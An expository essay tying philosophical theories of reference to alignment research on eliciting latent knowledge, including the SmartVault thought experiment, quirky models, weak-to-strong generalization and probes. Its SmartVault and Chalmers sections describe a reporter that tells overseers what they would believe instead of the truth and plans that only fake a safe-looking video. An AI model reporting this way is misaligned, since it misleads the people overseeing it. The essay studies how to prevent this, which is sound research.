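Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja thought this study was flawed and ran two experiments. They let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", which is what someone who noticed two senses of the word should say. According to Devitt and Porter, only 17 per cent chose that answer. Jylkkä reports that the results support the view that hidden structure alone determines what a natural-kind word refers to. If so, calling a spinel a ruby was a mistake even when nobody could have known it,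 provided the samples that fixed the word's reference were corundum.

Devitt and Porter distrust this evidence because it relies on asking people what words refer to, and someone can speak a language well without being a good judge of that. They tried to get people to use a word instead. Their participants read that medieval biologists had described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with scales and poisonous breath. No such animal ever existed, but historians had found that the biologists had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. Eighty people then wrote what a textbook should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 who gave clear answers, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 as imaginary.

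Other participants judged ready-made sentences, and the wording had a large effect. In one group of 38 people, 89 per cent agreed that catoblepas "were real animals that were falsely described", while in another group of 40, 82.5 per cent agreed that they "did not really exist". When 62 people judged both sentences in turn, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both.

These results are hard to reconcile with a theory that a word's history always determines what it refers to, and nearly as hard to reconcile with any other theory. Devitt and Porter suspect that the test is flawed. The participants had never seen "catoblepas" before, so it had no settled meaning in their language for the experiment to uncover. Devitt and Porter argue that many experiments share this fault or use stories too fantastic to judge. "Ruby" would be a fairer test because it is a familiar word with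 a real discovery behind it.

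## The diamond in the vault: translating a machine's concepts from human labels

Nobody can ask a medieval jeweller what he would have said about a spinel that failed a hardness test. Engineers who train an AI system on people's answers are better placed, because they have a record of every answer and can sometimes find out later which were wrong. They also have to decide what to do when a component of the system learns the mistakes too.

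Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out a thought experiment about this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They wanted to know how to train an AI system to report what it represents about the world when people can't check the answer.

### The vault and its two reporters

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. These are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its main component is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for plans they would approve.

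Some plans look good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a copy or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap or the tampering in its internal states. The engineers therefore add a reporter, a second component that reads those states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on videos that people feel able to judge and hope it will also answer correctly about harder ones.

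Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human judge both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which the probabilities of each variable's values depend on the variables that feed into it. The judge's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

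A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers accordingly. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the planned actions to work out what the judge would conclude, and gives that as its answer. If the judge made no mistakes about the training videos, both reporters gave the same answers in training, so those answers can't be used to distinguish them. Once a thief is good enough to fool the judge, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

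### Matching labels is a way of counting

Training adjusts the reporter to match as many of the judge's labels as possible. This applies the maximising standard, treating the labels as applications of the term and everything the reporter could compute as its candidate meanings.

Suppose there are 1,000 training videos. The judge labels 280 real diamonds and 520 glass copies "yes", and 200 empty pedestals "no". As in the imaginary ruby market, 65 per cent of the "yes" labels are mistakes. The table shows how many labels each reporter matches.

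| When the reporter answers "yes" | Diamonds (280) | Copies (520) | Empty (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a diamond is there (direct translator) | 280 | 0 | 200 | 480 |
| When a glass copy is there | 0 | 520 | 200 | 720 |
| When the judge would see a diamond (human simulator) | 280 | 520 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Always | 280 | 520 | 0 | 800 |

The direct translator comes last, and it also fails the majority standard. Reading "diamond" as "would look like a diamond to the judge" turns every mistake into a correct application, just as the disjunctive referent "corundum or spinel" does.

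"Would look like a diamond to the judge" is also harder to reject, because the judge's denials don't count against it. Suppose the judge spots air bubbles in 30 of the copies and labels those "no". "Diamond or glass copy" gets these 30 wrong, but "would look like a diamond to the judge" gets them right. It fits the labels as perfectly as the set of exactly those boats the harbour visitor called "yawls" fits the visitor's usage, but unlike that set, it also covers every new case. It isn't contrived either, since people's reactions to pictures follow real patterns, and a good predictor probably has to model them anyway.

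Christiano and colleagues point out that a single mistake by the judge is enough to make the human simulator fit the labels better, but the mistake must be systematic, so that the simulator can predict it. If the judge presses the wrong key at random on 2 per cent of the videos, neither reporter can anticipate the slips, and both match about 98 per cent of the labels.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the person or mechanism evaluating the answers makes mistakes that a system can learn, then every "robustly capable" system simulates the evaluator. A robustly capable system is by definition one that scores as well as possible, and the best score here requires copying the mistakes. But real training usually stops short of the best score, so a few bad labels needn't have this effect in practice.

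### Where the comparison with reference fails

We counted uses of "ruby" to find out what the word meant, so the interpretation with the best score was supposed to be correct because of that score. Nobody claims that a reporter is correct because it fits the labels best. The judge's question already has a meaning, and the 520 labels are false because glass copies are not diamonds. The labels also don't determine what the predictor's states represent. Training only selects which of the available facts the reporter passes on. The vault is therefore not a counterexample to the principle of charity. A philosopher can hold that "diamond" gets its reference from how a whole community uses it, and still agree that training on this judge's labels produces the wrong reporter.

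But this assumes that "diamond", as the judge uses it, refers to diamonds. If most of the stones people had ever called diamonds were glass, we would have the same problem as in the gem market. Christiano and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only questions whose answers would be clear to someone who understood what had happened. Friedl and colleagues assume that each question picks out one variable in a language that the developers share with the system. They admit that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's model corresponded to that variable.

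A theory of reference would also help explain what makes a translation correct, which the 2021 report does not specify precisely. The report's idea is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, where "corresponds" means much the same as "refers". A direct translator should therefore go from the predictor's variables to the real things they stand for, and from those to the judge's variables.

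One of the report's examples shows how hard this could be. An AI system attributes flu to viruses, while the people questioning it think that miasma, or bad air, causes it. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to answer that miasma was present, because the pattern that people use the word to explain has a real cause. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests one by one, they would like it to answer that there was no miasma. This is close to the causal theory, since "miasma" then refers to whatever normally produces such outbreaks. They don't rely on the example, because they think that the human theory of miasma is too poor to give clear answers and that working out what the system should do is a problem for philosophers.

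### Better-informed judges

Giving experts more weight seemed to help with "ruby", at least when the experts were right more than half the time. Suppose a jeweller relabels the 1,000 videos and recognises 500 of the 520 copies, and only her labels count. The direct translator matches 980 of her labels, and a simulator of the original judge matches 500. If these are the only two candidates, the direct translator now fits best by a wide margin.

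But a simulator of the jeweller matches all 1,000 labels, including those on the 20 copies that fooled her. In the gem market, the candidates stayed the same however much weight the experts had, but here each new judge adds a candidate, the reporter that predicts that judge's answers. If the engineers use both sets of labels and give the jeweller's more weight, they only change whose answers a reporter must predict to score well. Even if she recognised every copy, the direct translator would only tie with the simulator.

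The best-informed judge in Christiano and colleagues' discussion is someone who operates the vault and therefore knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates this observer will get many of them wrong. A reporter that simulated someone who checks all hundred would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

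AI assistants could also teach the judges more science. But automatic training may find useful patterns with far fewer resources than people need to understand them. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may take far fewer resources than training a system that can explain why each protein folds as it does. As a last resort, the judges could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might not contain anything corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and then the best-informed judges could no longer answer the question.

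Better judges are still worth having. A simulator of the jeweller is fooled by 20 copies rather than 520, which would be good enough for many purposes. The report also suggests that people who know about different things should each label the cases they understand, which is more sensible than giving each person a fixed weight. But better labels can't make the direct translator fit *better* than a simulator of whoever supplied them.

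### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the engineers need some other reason to prefer one. Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect labels don't guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training. This holds for any training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce the human simulator, and it doesn't apply to methods that favour some reporters because of how they work internally.

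Christiano and colleagues consider several such methods. The simplest is to penalise complexity, so that training minimises

$$\text{mismatched labels} + \lambda \times \text{complexity}.$$

This is the same trade-off as the one between fit and naturalness, except that engineers can measure complexity, for instance by the size of the reporter's parameters. Penalising complexity seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the judge's, whereas a human simulator needs a model of how people reason.

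But the human simulator's size depends only on the judge, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and infer from these numbers a few kinds of object, such as one that flickers and one that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, which could be enormous. A human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. "Diamond" might similarly be a simple concept for the judge but a very complicated one in the predictor's terms, and then the penalty would wrongly favour the human simulator.

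A more promising method is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose that an innocent-looking action gives a 49 per cent chance of undetectable tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the thief. The diamond then appears safe about half the time. The judge doesn't know that the action matters and thinks tampering and a successful defence equally likely. A human simulator will report each of them about 25 per cent of the time but hardly ever both together. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. A direct translator would report no such pattern. This evidence doesn't depend on any label being right. But a reporter could learn to pass the checks that people think of, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether that would be harder than answering honestly.

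These methods are meant to break ties, but there is no tie when the labels are mostly mistaken. In the table, a reporter that always answers "yes" matches 800 labels and is as simple as a reporter can be. The direct translator matches only 480 and is more complicated, so it scores worse at every value of $\lambda$. A penalty on complexity can favor the direct translator only if mistakes are rare. With 790 diamonds, 10 copies and 200 empty pedestals, it would match 990 labels and the human simulator would match 1,000, so the penalty would have to make up a difference of only ten.

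Christiano and colleagues expect that a method which works on perfect labels will also tolerate a few errors. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. One way they suggest to reduce errors is to find the few labels that have an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, then check or discard them. That could work with 10 bad labels, but with 520 the mistakes outnumber the correct "yes" answers, so they wouldn't stand out.

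They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how the judge might be wrong, so that the judge gives no label in doubtful cases. If this removed only the 520 mistakes, the direct translator would match all the remaining labels. But a judge who can't tell a copy from a diamond has just as much reason to withdraw the 280 correct answers. That would leave only the labels for empty pedestals, and a reporter that always answered "no" would match them perfectly.

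For practical use, the report recommends training several reporters in different ways and rejecting any plan if even one of them reports tampering, regardless of how many say the diamond is safe. This seems a sensible precaution when wrongly saying the diamond is safe would do far more harm than wrongly reporting tampering, provided that nobody has trained a reporter just to raise alarms.

### Interpreting the machine without the labels

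Chalmers proposes to work out an AI system's attitudes to whole propositions from its internal workings and its surroundings, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, since a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could represent either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of what a system judges to be true and what it aims at, with probabilities. If the vault's log included "The stone on the pedestal is glass", the owner wouldn't need a reporter.

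Philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding what an internal state represents. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. On the use principle, it represents whatever the processing and behaviour it causes are directed at. Neither principle depends on how many human labels are true, so on either one the predictor could represent a glass copy correctly even when every judge calls it a diamond.

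Applying the information principle to the reporter's own answers gives a less welcome result. In the training videos, "yes" and "no" always match how the stone looks to the judge, but they match whether a diamond is there only 48 per cent of the time. The principle therefore suggests that "yes" means "looks like a diamond". The use principle doesn't clearly settle what "yes" means. The owner hears "yes" and stops worrying, which makes sense only if it means that the diamond is there. But the system uses "yes" to select plans, and those plans may produce only a convincing picture. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly combine information with use. A combined theory would still have to specify which counts for more when they conflict, and whose use matters.

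Researchers also need labels to find out what a state represents. They often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some feature from a network's internal activity. As Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares held black or white pieces. They could train the probes on correct labels because the moves of a game determine the position. A probe trained on the vault judge's labels is another reporter, and it would fit those labels best by finding whatever state tracks the stone's appearance.

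Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity from a pattern for a black piece to one for a white piece, and its moves changed to suit the new position. A similar test could help in the vault. Suppose an engineer finds a state that might represent the presence of a diamond, switches it off, and checks what reading the predictor then gives for a scale under the pedestal. If only the predicted picture changes, the state probably represents appearance. If the predicted weight changes too, it probably represents something about the stone. The engineer needs to know how diamonds and glass differ in weight, but doesn't need any correct labels for the videos.

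Such tests can be hard to interpret. In another experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave advice about flying to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". An edited state may behave like a belief about the tower in some sentences but not in others.

### Maximising the interpreter's knowledge

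Cappelen and Dever use an example with the same structure as the vault. A bank trains a neural network, SmartCredit, on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs are close to the credit scores human assessors gave. SmartCredit gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She could equally read it as a prediction of what an assessor would have said about her, since that is what the training rewarded.

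Their proposal adapts Williamson's principle of knowledge maximisation to count the interpreter's knowledge instead of the interpreted system's, so we don't have to decide whether SmartCredit knows anything. But if we apply the principle to one output at a time, mostly mistaken labels cause the same problem as before. Suppose the assessors were wrong about 65 of every 100 customers, and SmartCredit copies their judgments faithfully. If its scores are about creditworthiness, a bank that trusts them gets 65 false beliefs and 35 true ones, and the true ones are too lucky to be knowledge. If the scores are about what an assessor would say, the bank can learn something from all 100. The principle then favours the interpretation that suits a human simulator, just as counting buyers' knowledge favoured "red gem".

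Cappelen and Dever can avoid this result because they offer the principle as a guide to choosing a theory of content for AI systems, not as a way to interpret each output. Their account of SmartCredit's "high risk" verdict adapts Kripke's theory to machines. It starts from the idea that the system's outputs are about risk because of its causal history. The assessors were trying to judge whether people would repay their loans, and the network's outputs acquired that subject through training, however bad the assessors' judgement was.

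On that theory, SmartCredit's scores can be wrong for most of its customers and still be about their credit. Lucie also needs this interpretation if she wants to complain. If 550 only meant that an assessor would have scored her 550, the bank could reply that the number was accurate.

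## Language models trained on systematically wrong labels

The vault is hypothetical, but researchers have run smaller versions of the experiment on language models. They train a model on systematically wrong labels, then check whether it has learned the intended concept or the mistaken one. They can check this because they introduced the errors themselves or set aside correct answers.

As with the vault, the labels already have a meaning, so these experiments can't establish what a word refers to. But they do show when fitting a set of uses leads to the right candidate even though many of the uses are wrong, and what extra information is needed when fitting alone fails.

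### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of relying on careful uses in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight existing models separately on each of twelve narrow tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each task was a set of questions with two possible answers. The label was correct when the name "Alice" appeared in a question, but followed a rule that produces fairly plausible mistakes when "Bob" appeared. Under Bob's rules, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, the capital of a region is always its largest city, and a place is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

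The researchers then fitted probes to the models' internal activity, using only questions with Alice's name. A probe that predicts Alice's labels might be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output. These are the same on Alice's questions, just as the direct translator and the human simulator agreed on the vault's easy videos. The researchers therefore tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the two answers differ.

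They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The floor was the score of a probe fitted on Bob's own labels, and the ceiling was the score of a probe fitted on correct labels in Alice's questions. The result is the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

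The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. So the correct answers could still mostly be recovered from the models' internal activity, even on questions that the models were answering wrongly.

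A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe. They could apply this rule without labels from Bob's questions.

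They also ran the test in reverse, fitting probes to Bob's labels on Bob's questions and applying them to Alice's questions. These probes didn't switch to the model's output either, although the output was now correct. A probe apparently keeps tracking whichever concept its labels picked out, true or false. The first test's success therefore depended on choosing Alice, which the researchers could do because they had written her labels.

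For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that a correct minority can outvote a mistaken majority. The probes never saw Bob's labels, so a hundred times as many wouldn't have changed the result. Two other methods, which need almost no labels, did worse when the researchers fitted them on everyone's questions instead of only Alice's easy ones, even though this gave them more data. One of them, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the internal activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap with Alice's easy questions but only 15 per cent with everyone's. The other method fell from 54 to 36 per cent.

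The model's internal activity can provide some of this knowledge. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that measures how much a model's activity differs from its activity on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although none of Bob's questions were used to build it. But it detects departures from a trusted set, whether or not they are mistakes. If the trusted set had been Bob's, it would presumably have flagged Alice's questions.

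The set-up was also favourable because the models had to keep answering correctly for Alice, so the correct answer remained useful throughout. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that researchers had trained further to implant false facts. To a general truth probe, the implanted falsehoods looked more like known truths than known falsehoods. When nothing in the training contradicts an error, there may be much less of the truth left for a probe to find.

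### Strong students and weak teachers

In the quirky models, somebody had separated the good labels from the bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when nobody has separated them. Using models from the GPT-4 family, then among the most capable, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They wanted to know whether the larger model would learn the task or learn to imitate the smaller one.

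On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and a version of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. In chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were closer in size.

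The students often agreed with the teacher at a higher rate than the teacher was right, so they had clearly copied some of its errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy tended to rise early in training and then fall as it fitted the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to do so.

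Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method gives weight to the answers the student already tended to give, somewhat as Jackman gives weight to entrenched commitments. It can help only if the student's earlier training gave it a better grasp of the task than the teacher's labels convey.

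These results don't show that a correct minority is enough. On a question with two answers, a teacher that is wrong more than half the time does worse than chance, and these teachers had learned from correct labels. One of the less accurate teachers, an old image classifier, labelled 56.6 per cent of photographs correctly. The best student trained on its labels reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for the same student trained on correct labels.

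### The same number of errors in different patterns

Burns and colleagues also compared systematic errors with scattered ones, as in the ruby market, while keeping the number of errors fixed. In one experiment, teacher and student were simple classifiers that read the same features of some science questions. The teacher used only part of the features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student did hardly any better than the teacher. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

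A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could imitate. The student roughly matched the teacher's accuracy before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as averaging did with the thermometer's readings.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues included the teacher's answer in every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Rewarding confidence raised it only to about 5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on the original tasks. The researchers warn that their main results may be too optimistic, because future models will probably be good at predicting human mistakes.

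*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a more exact account, in which a student inherits the parts of a teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. This matters for how we weight speakers. Suppose one teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and errs in a pattern the student can learn, while another is right 70 per cent of the time and errs at random. Given enough labels, a student of the first will end up near 80 per cent and a student of the second could end up near 100, so the less accurate teacher deserves more weight. For one simple mathematical kind of student, the paper shows that weights based only on the size and overlap of the teachers' errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weights.

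*Trust Functions* (2026) likewise reports theoretical results that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. It treats identifying the correct weak labels as the key problem. One proposal, in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. This relies on the student's own judgment to identify good labels, so it seems likely to work only if the student isn't confident about the errors it has inherited.

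Another proposal resembles giving extra weight to experts. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that assigns each annotator an expertise between 0 and 1, the probability that the annotator's label matches the truth. The method has no access to the true labels, so it presumably estimates expertise from how well an annotator's labels fit everything else. That should identify careless annotators. But if most annotators share one mistake, their labels will fit together very well, and the few annotators who are right may get the low scores.

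The error patterns in these experiments are also all artificial. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark for recognising names in text, where real mistakes by experts, crowd workers and programs were considerably harder to overcome than simulated ones.

### When most of the labels are wrong

Krestnikov (2026) raised the share of errors past one half in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared with both correct and incorrect worked solutions. The models were trained on nothing else, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics. The errors were random in some training sets and "coherent" in others, meaning that a single false rule produced all the errors for one type of problem.

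The choice of measure affects whether a model appears to favour the truth. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct and the other half are spread evenly over $N$ wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of $1/2$ and each wrong one a probability of $1/(2N)$. If we compare the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, the correct one is more probable whenever $N$ is 2 or more, even though the model has no tendency towards truth. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together, and he withdraws several claims from an earlier version of the paper that relied on single comparisons. Comparing with each wrong solution separately corresponds closely to the maximising standard for choosing a referent, and comparing with all of them together corresponds closely to the majority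 standard.

A model with 86 million parameters, trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, gave the correct ones 59 per cent of the probability when the errors were random and 49 per cent when they were coherent. The next table shows the results when Krestnikov added more random errors. Its first row is below 59 because the table covers a somewhat wider set of problems.

| Solutions per problem | Correct share if the model only reproduces frequencies | Correct share in the trained model |
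|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 1 random error | 50% | 56% |
| 1 correct, 2 random errors | 33% | 45% |
| 1 correct, 4 random errors | 20% | 36% |

With four errors for every correct solution, the correct one no longer got most of the probability, but its share of the probability was still much larger than its share of the text. It beat a single wrong solution in 76 per cent of comparisons. So when errors were scattered, a correct minority of one in five was usually enough to meet the maximising standard, though not the majority standard.

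Coherent errors gave the opposite result. The model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. Frequency mostly determined the outcome, as it did when 65 of every 100 "rubies" were spinels.

Nothing outside the training text identified the correct solutions. Their advantage over random errors seems to come from being predictable from the problem. A coherent false rule makes wrong answers just as predictable, so that advantage disappears. Krestnikov tested this by letting a single visible digit in the problem determine which of several wrong answers appeared. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent, although the correct solution still beat the specific wrong answer in the text. He can't tell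 whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less sure of the correct one.

The one exception is a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Models of every size gave it less than half of the probability, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. His models are also very small by current standards, he wrote the paper alone, and on his main set of problems the advantage over random errors appeared only in the largest of the four original sizes. The contrast between the two kinds of error did persist up to 3 billion parameters. The result for coherent errors also held in ordinary prose. When he consistently changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example turning every "France" into "Japan", models preferred the original no more often than chance.

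### Choosing the labels that fit together

If labels are unreliable, one response is to ignore them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a language model label a set of claims by looking for the labels that cohere best. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives a set of labels the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I$$

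where $y_i$ is the label on claim $x_i$, $P$ is the probability that the model gives this label after reading the others, $I$ counts logical conflicts, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A conflict arises, for instance, if two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the others make most likely, repairs any conflicts, and keeps the change if the score rises (and occasionally if it falls, so as not to get stuck).

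This resembles charity as overall coherence, because the best reading of each item is whichever best fits the readings of all the others. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels.

| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with coherent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
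| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On a fourth task, judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, coherent labels gave 68.0 per cent and labels from individual people gave 65.5 per cent. The blog task is the most striking because the human annotators were right about only 53.8 per cent of the training examples. The method did well there because it did not use their labels, which would have been almost useless.

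When all the initial labels were wrong, the method's accuracy on the misconception questions also fell only moderately, because the search goes back and revises earlier labels. So the method doesn't need any of its first labels to be correct. The information that corrects them comes from the model's earlier training on human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data. Coherence works here because a well-informed model evaluates it, much as Davidson's interpreter relies on his own beliefs about when it is raining.

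One result seems to conflict with the experiments on weak teachers. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the coherent labels. Models did worse with the random errors than with the coherent ones. The researchers suspect that the coherent labels better match the model's own understanding of the task. The amount of data may also matter. They put the labels in a prompt, which had room for only 160 examples in one task, while Burns and colleagues had 13,000 labels over which random errors could cancel out.

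### When another concept fits better

Coherence alone isn't enough to identify the correct labels. A set of labels that calls every claim true is perfectly predictable, like an interpretation on which every sentence means that 1 = 1. Without the penalty for logical conflicts, the search on the chatbot task almost always ended with labels like these.

The method also can't find a concept that the model wouldn't expect. Wen and colleagues imagined people who prefer any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's labels matched this preference no more often than chance. This is a serious limit if we want to know what somebody means by a word, because a method that never looks at how people use "better" can only return the interpreter's own idea of it. An interpreter who already thinks of rubies as corundum would label a medieval jeweller's stones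 correctly by modern standards, but learn nothing about the jeweller.

More worryingly, a method can pick out a concept that has nothing to do with the question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several methods that use either no labels or only labels for easier tasks. The tests didn't include Wen and colleagues' method, but they did include a related one that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. One test used political statements that had both a rating for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the researchers asked for factual accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy ratings.

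Another test added an irrelevant feature to solutions of mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model, so a character's agreement lowers accuracy more than grammatical changes do. Combining several methods helped in some cases but didn't solve the problem.

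A probe may find the right feature but reverse true and false, because methods such as CCS find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without establishing which end is which. Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better against correct answers, and Mallen and colleagues used Alice's labels. Choosing the end takes very little outside information, in principle a single reliable yes or no. But if someone chose it by majority vote among labels that were mostly wrong, the probe would classify true statements as false.

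### What is true and what people believe

Common misconceptions are a natural example of systematic error, since many people make the same mistake and write it down. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared methods for telling true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, the set of misconception questions that Wen and colleagues used. Methods that rely on a model's output, such as the probability it assigns to an answer being true, scored between 0.44 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes of the model's internal activity, fitted on correct labels, scored 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary sets of questions, one model's output did about as well as its internal activity, so the difference appears mainly where the model confidently repeats a popular mistake.

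CCS, which doesn't use correct labels to find its direction, scored 0.54 to 0.85 on the same questions. So the models' internal activity largely distinguishes truth from popular belief, but finding the distinction reliably took correct labels. Wen and colleagues reached 90.9 per cent without such labels, which suggests that coherence can sometimes replace them. They say they couldn't check whether the benchmark was in the models' earlier training data, but they give reasons to think this doesn't explain their results.

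*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to the medieval jeweller's situation. It compares false claims that people of a past era believed with claims that were also false by that era's standards. A probe that separates these two groups points in a direction almost at right angles to a truth probe's. The model therefore seems to represent "people believed this then" separately from "this is true", which is what a direct translator would need when most of the people supplying the labels were mistaken. The paper notes that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and that plausible old falsehoods may affect them differently from the plain factual statements used to fit them.
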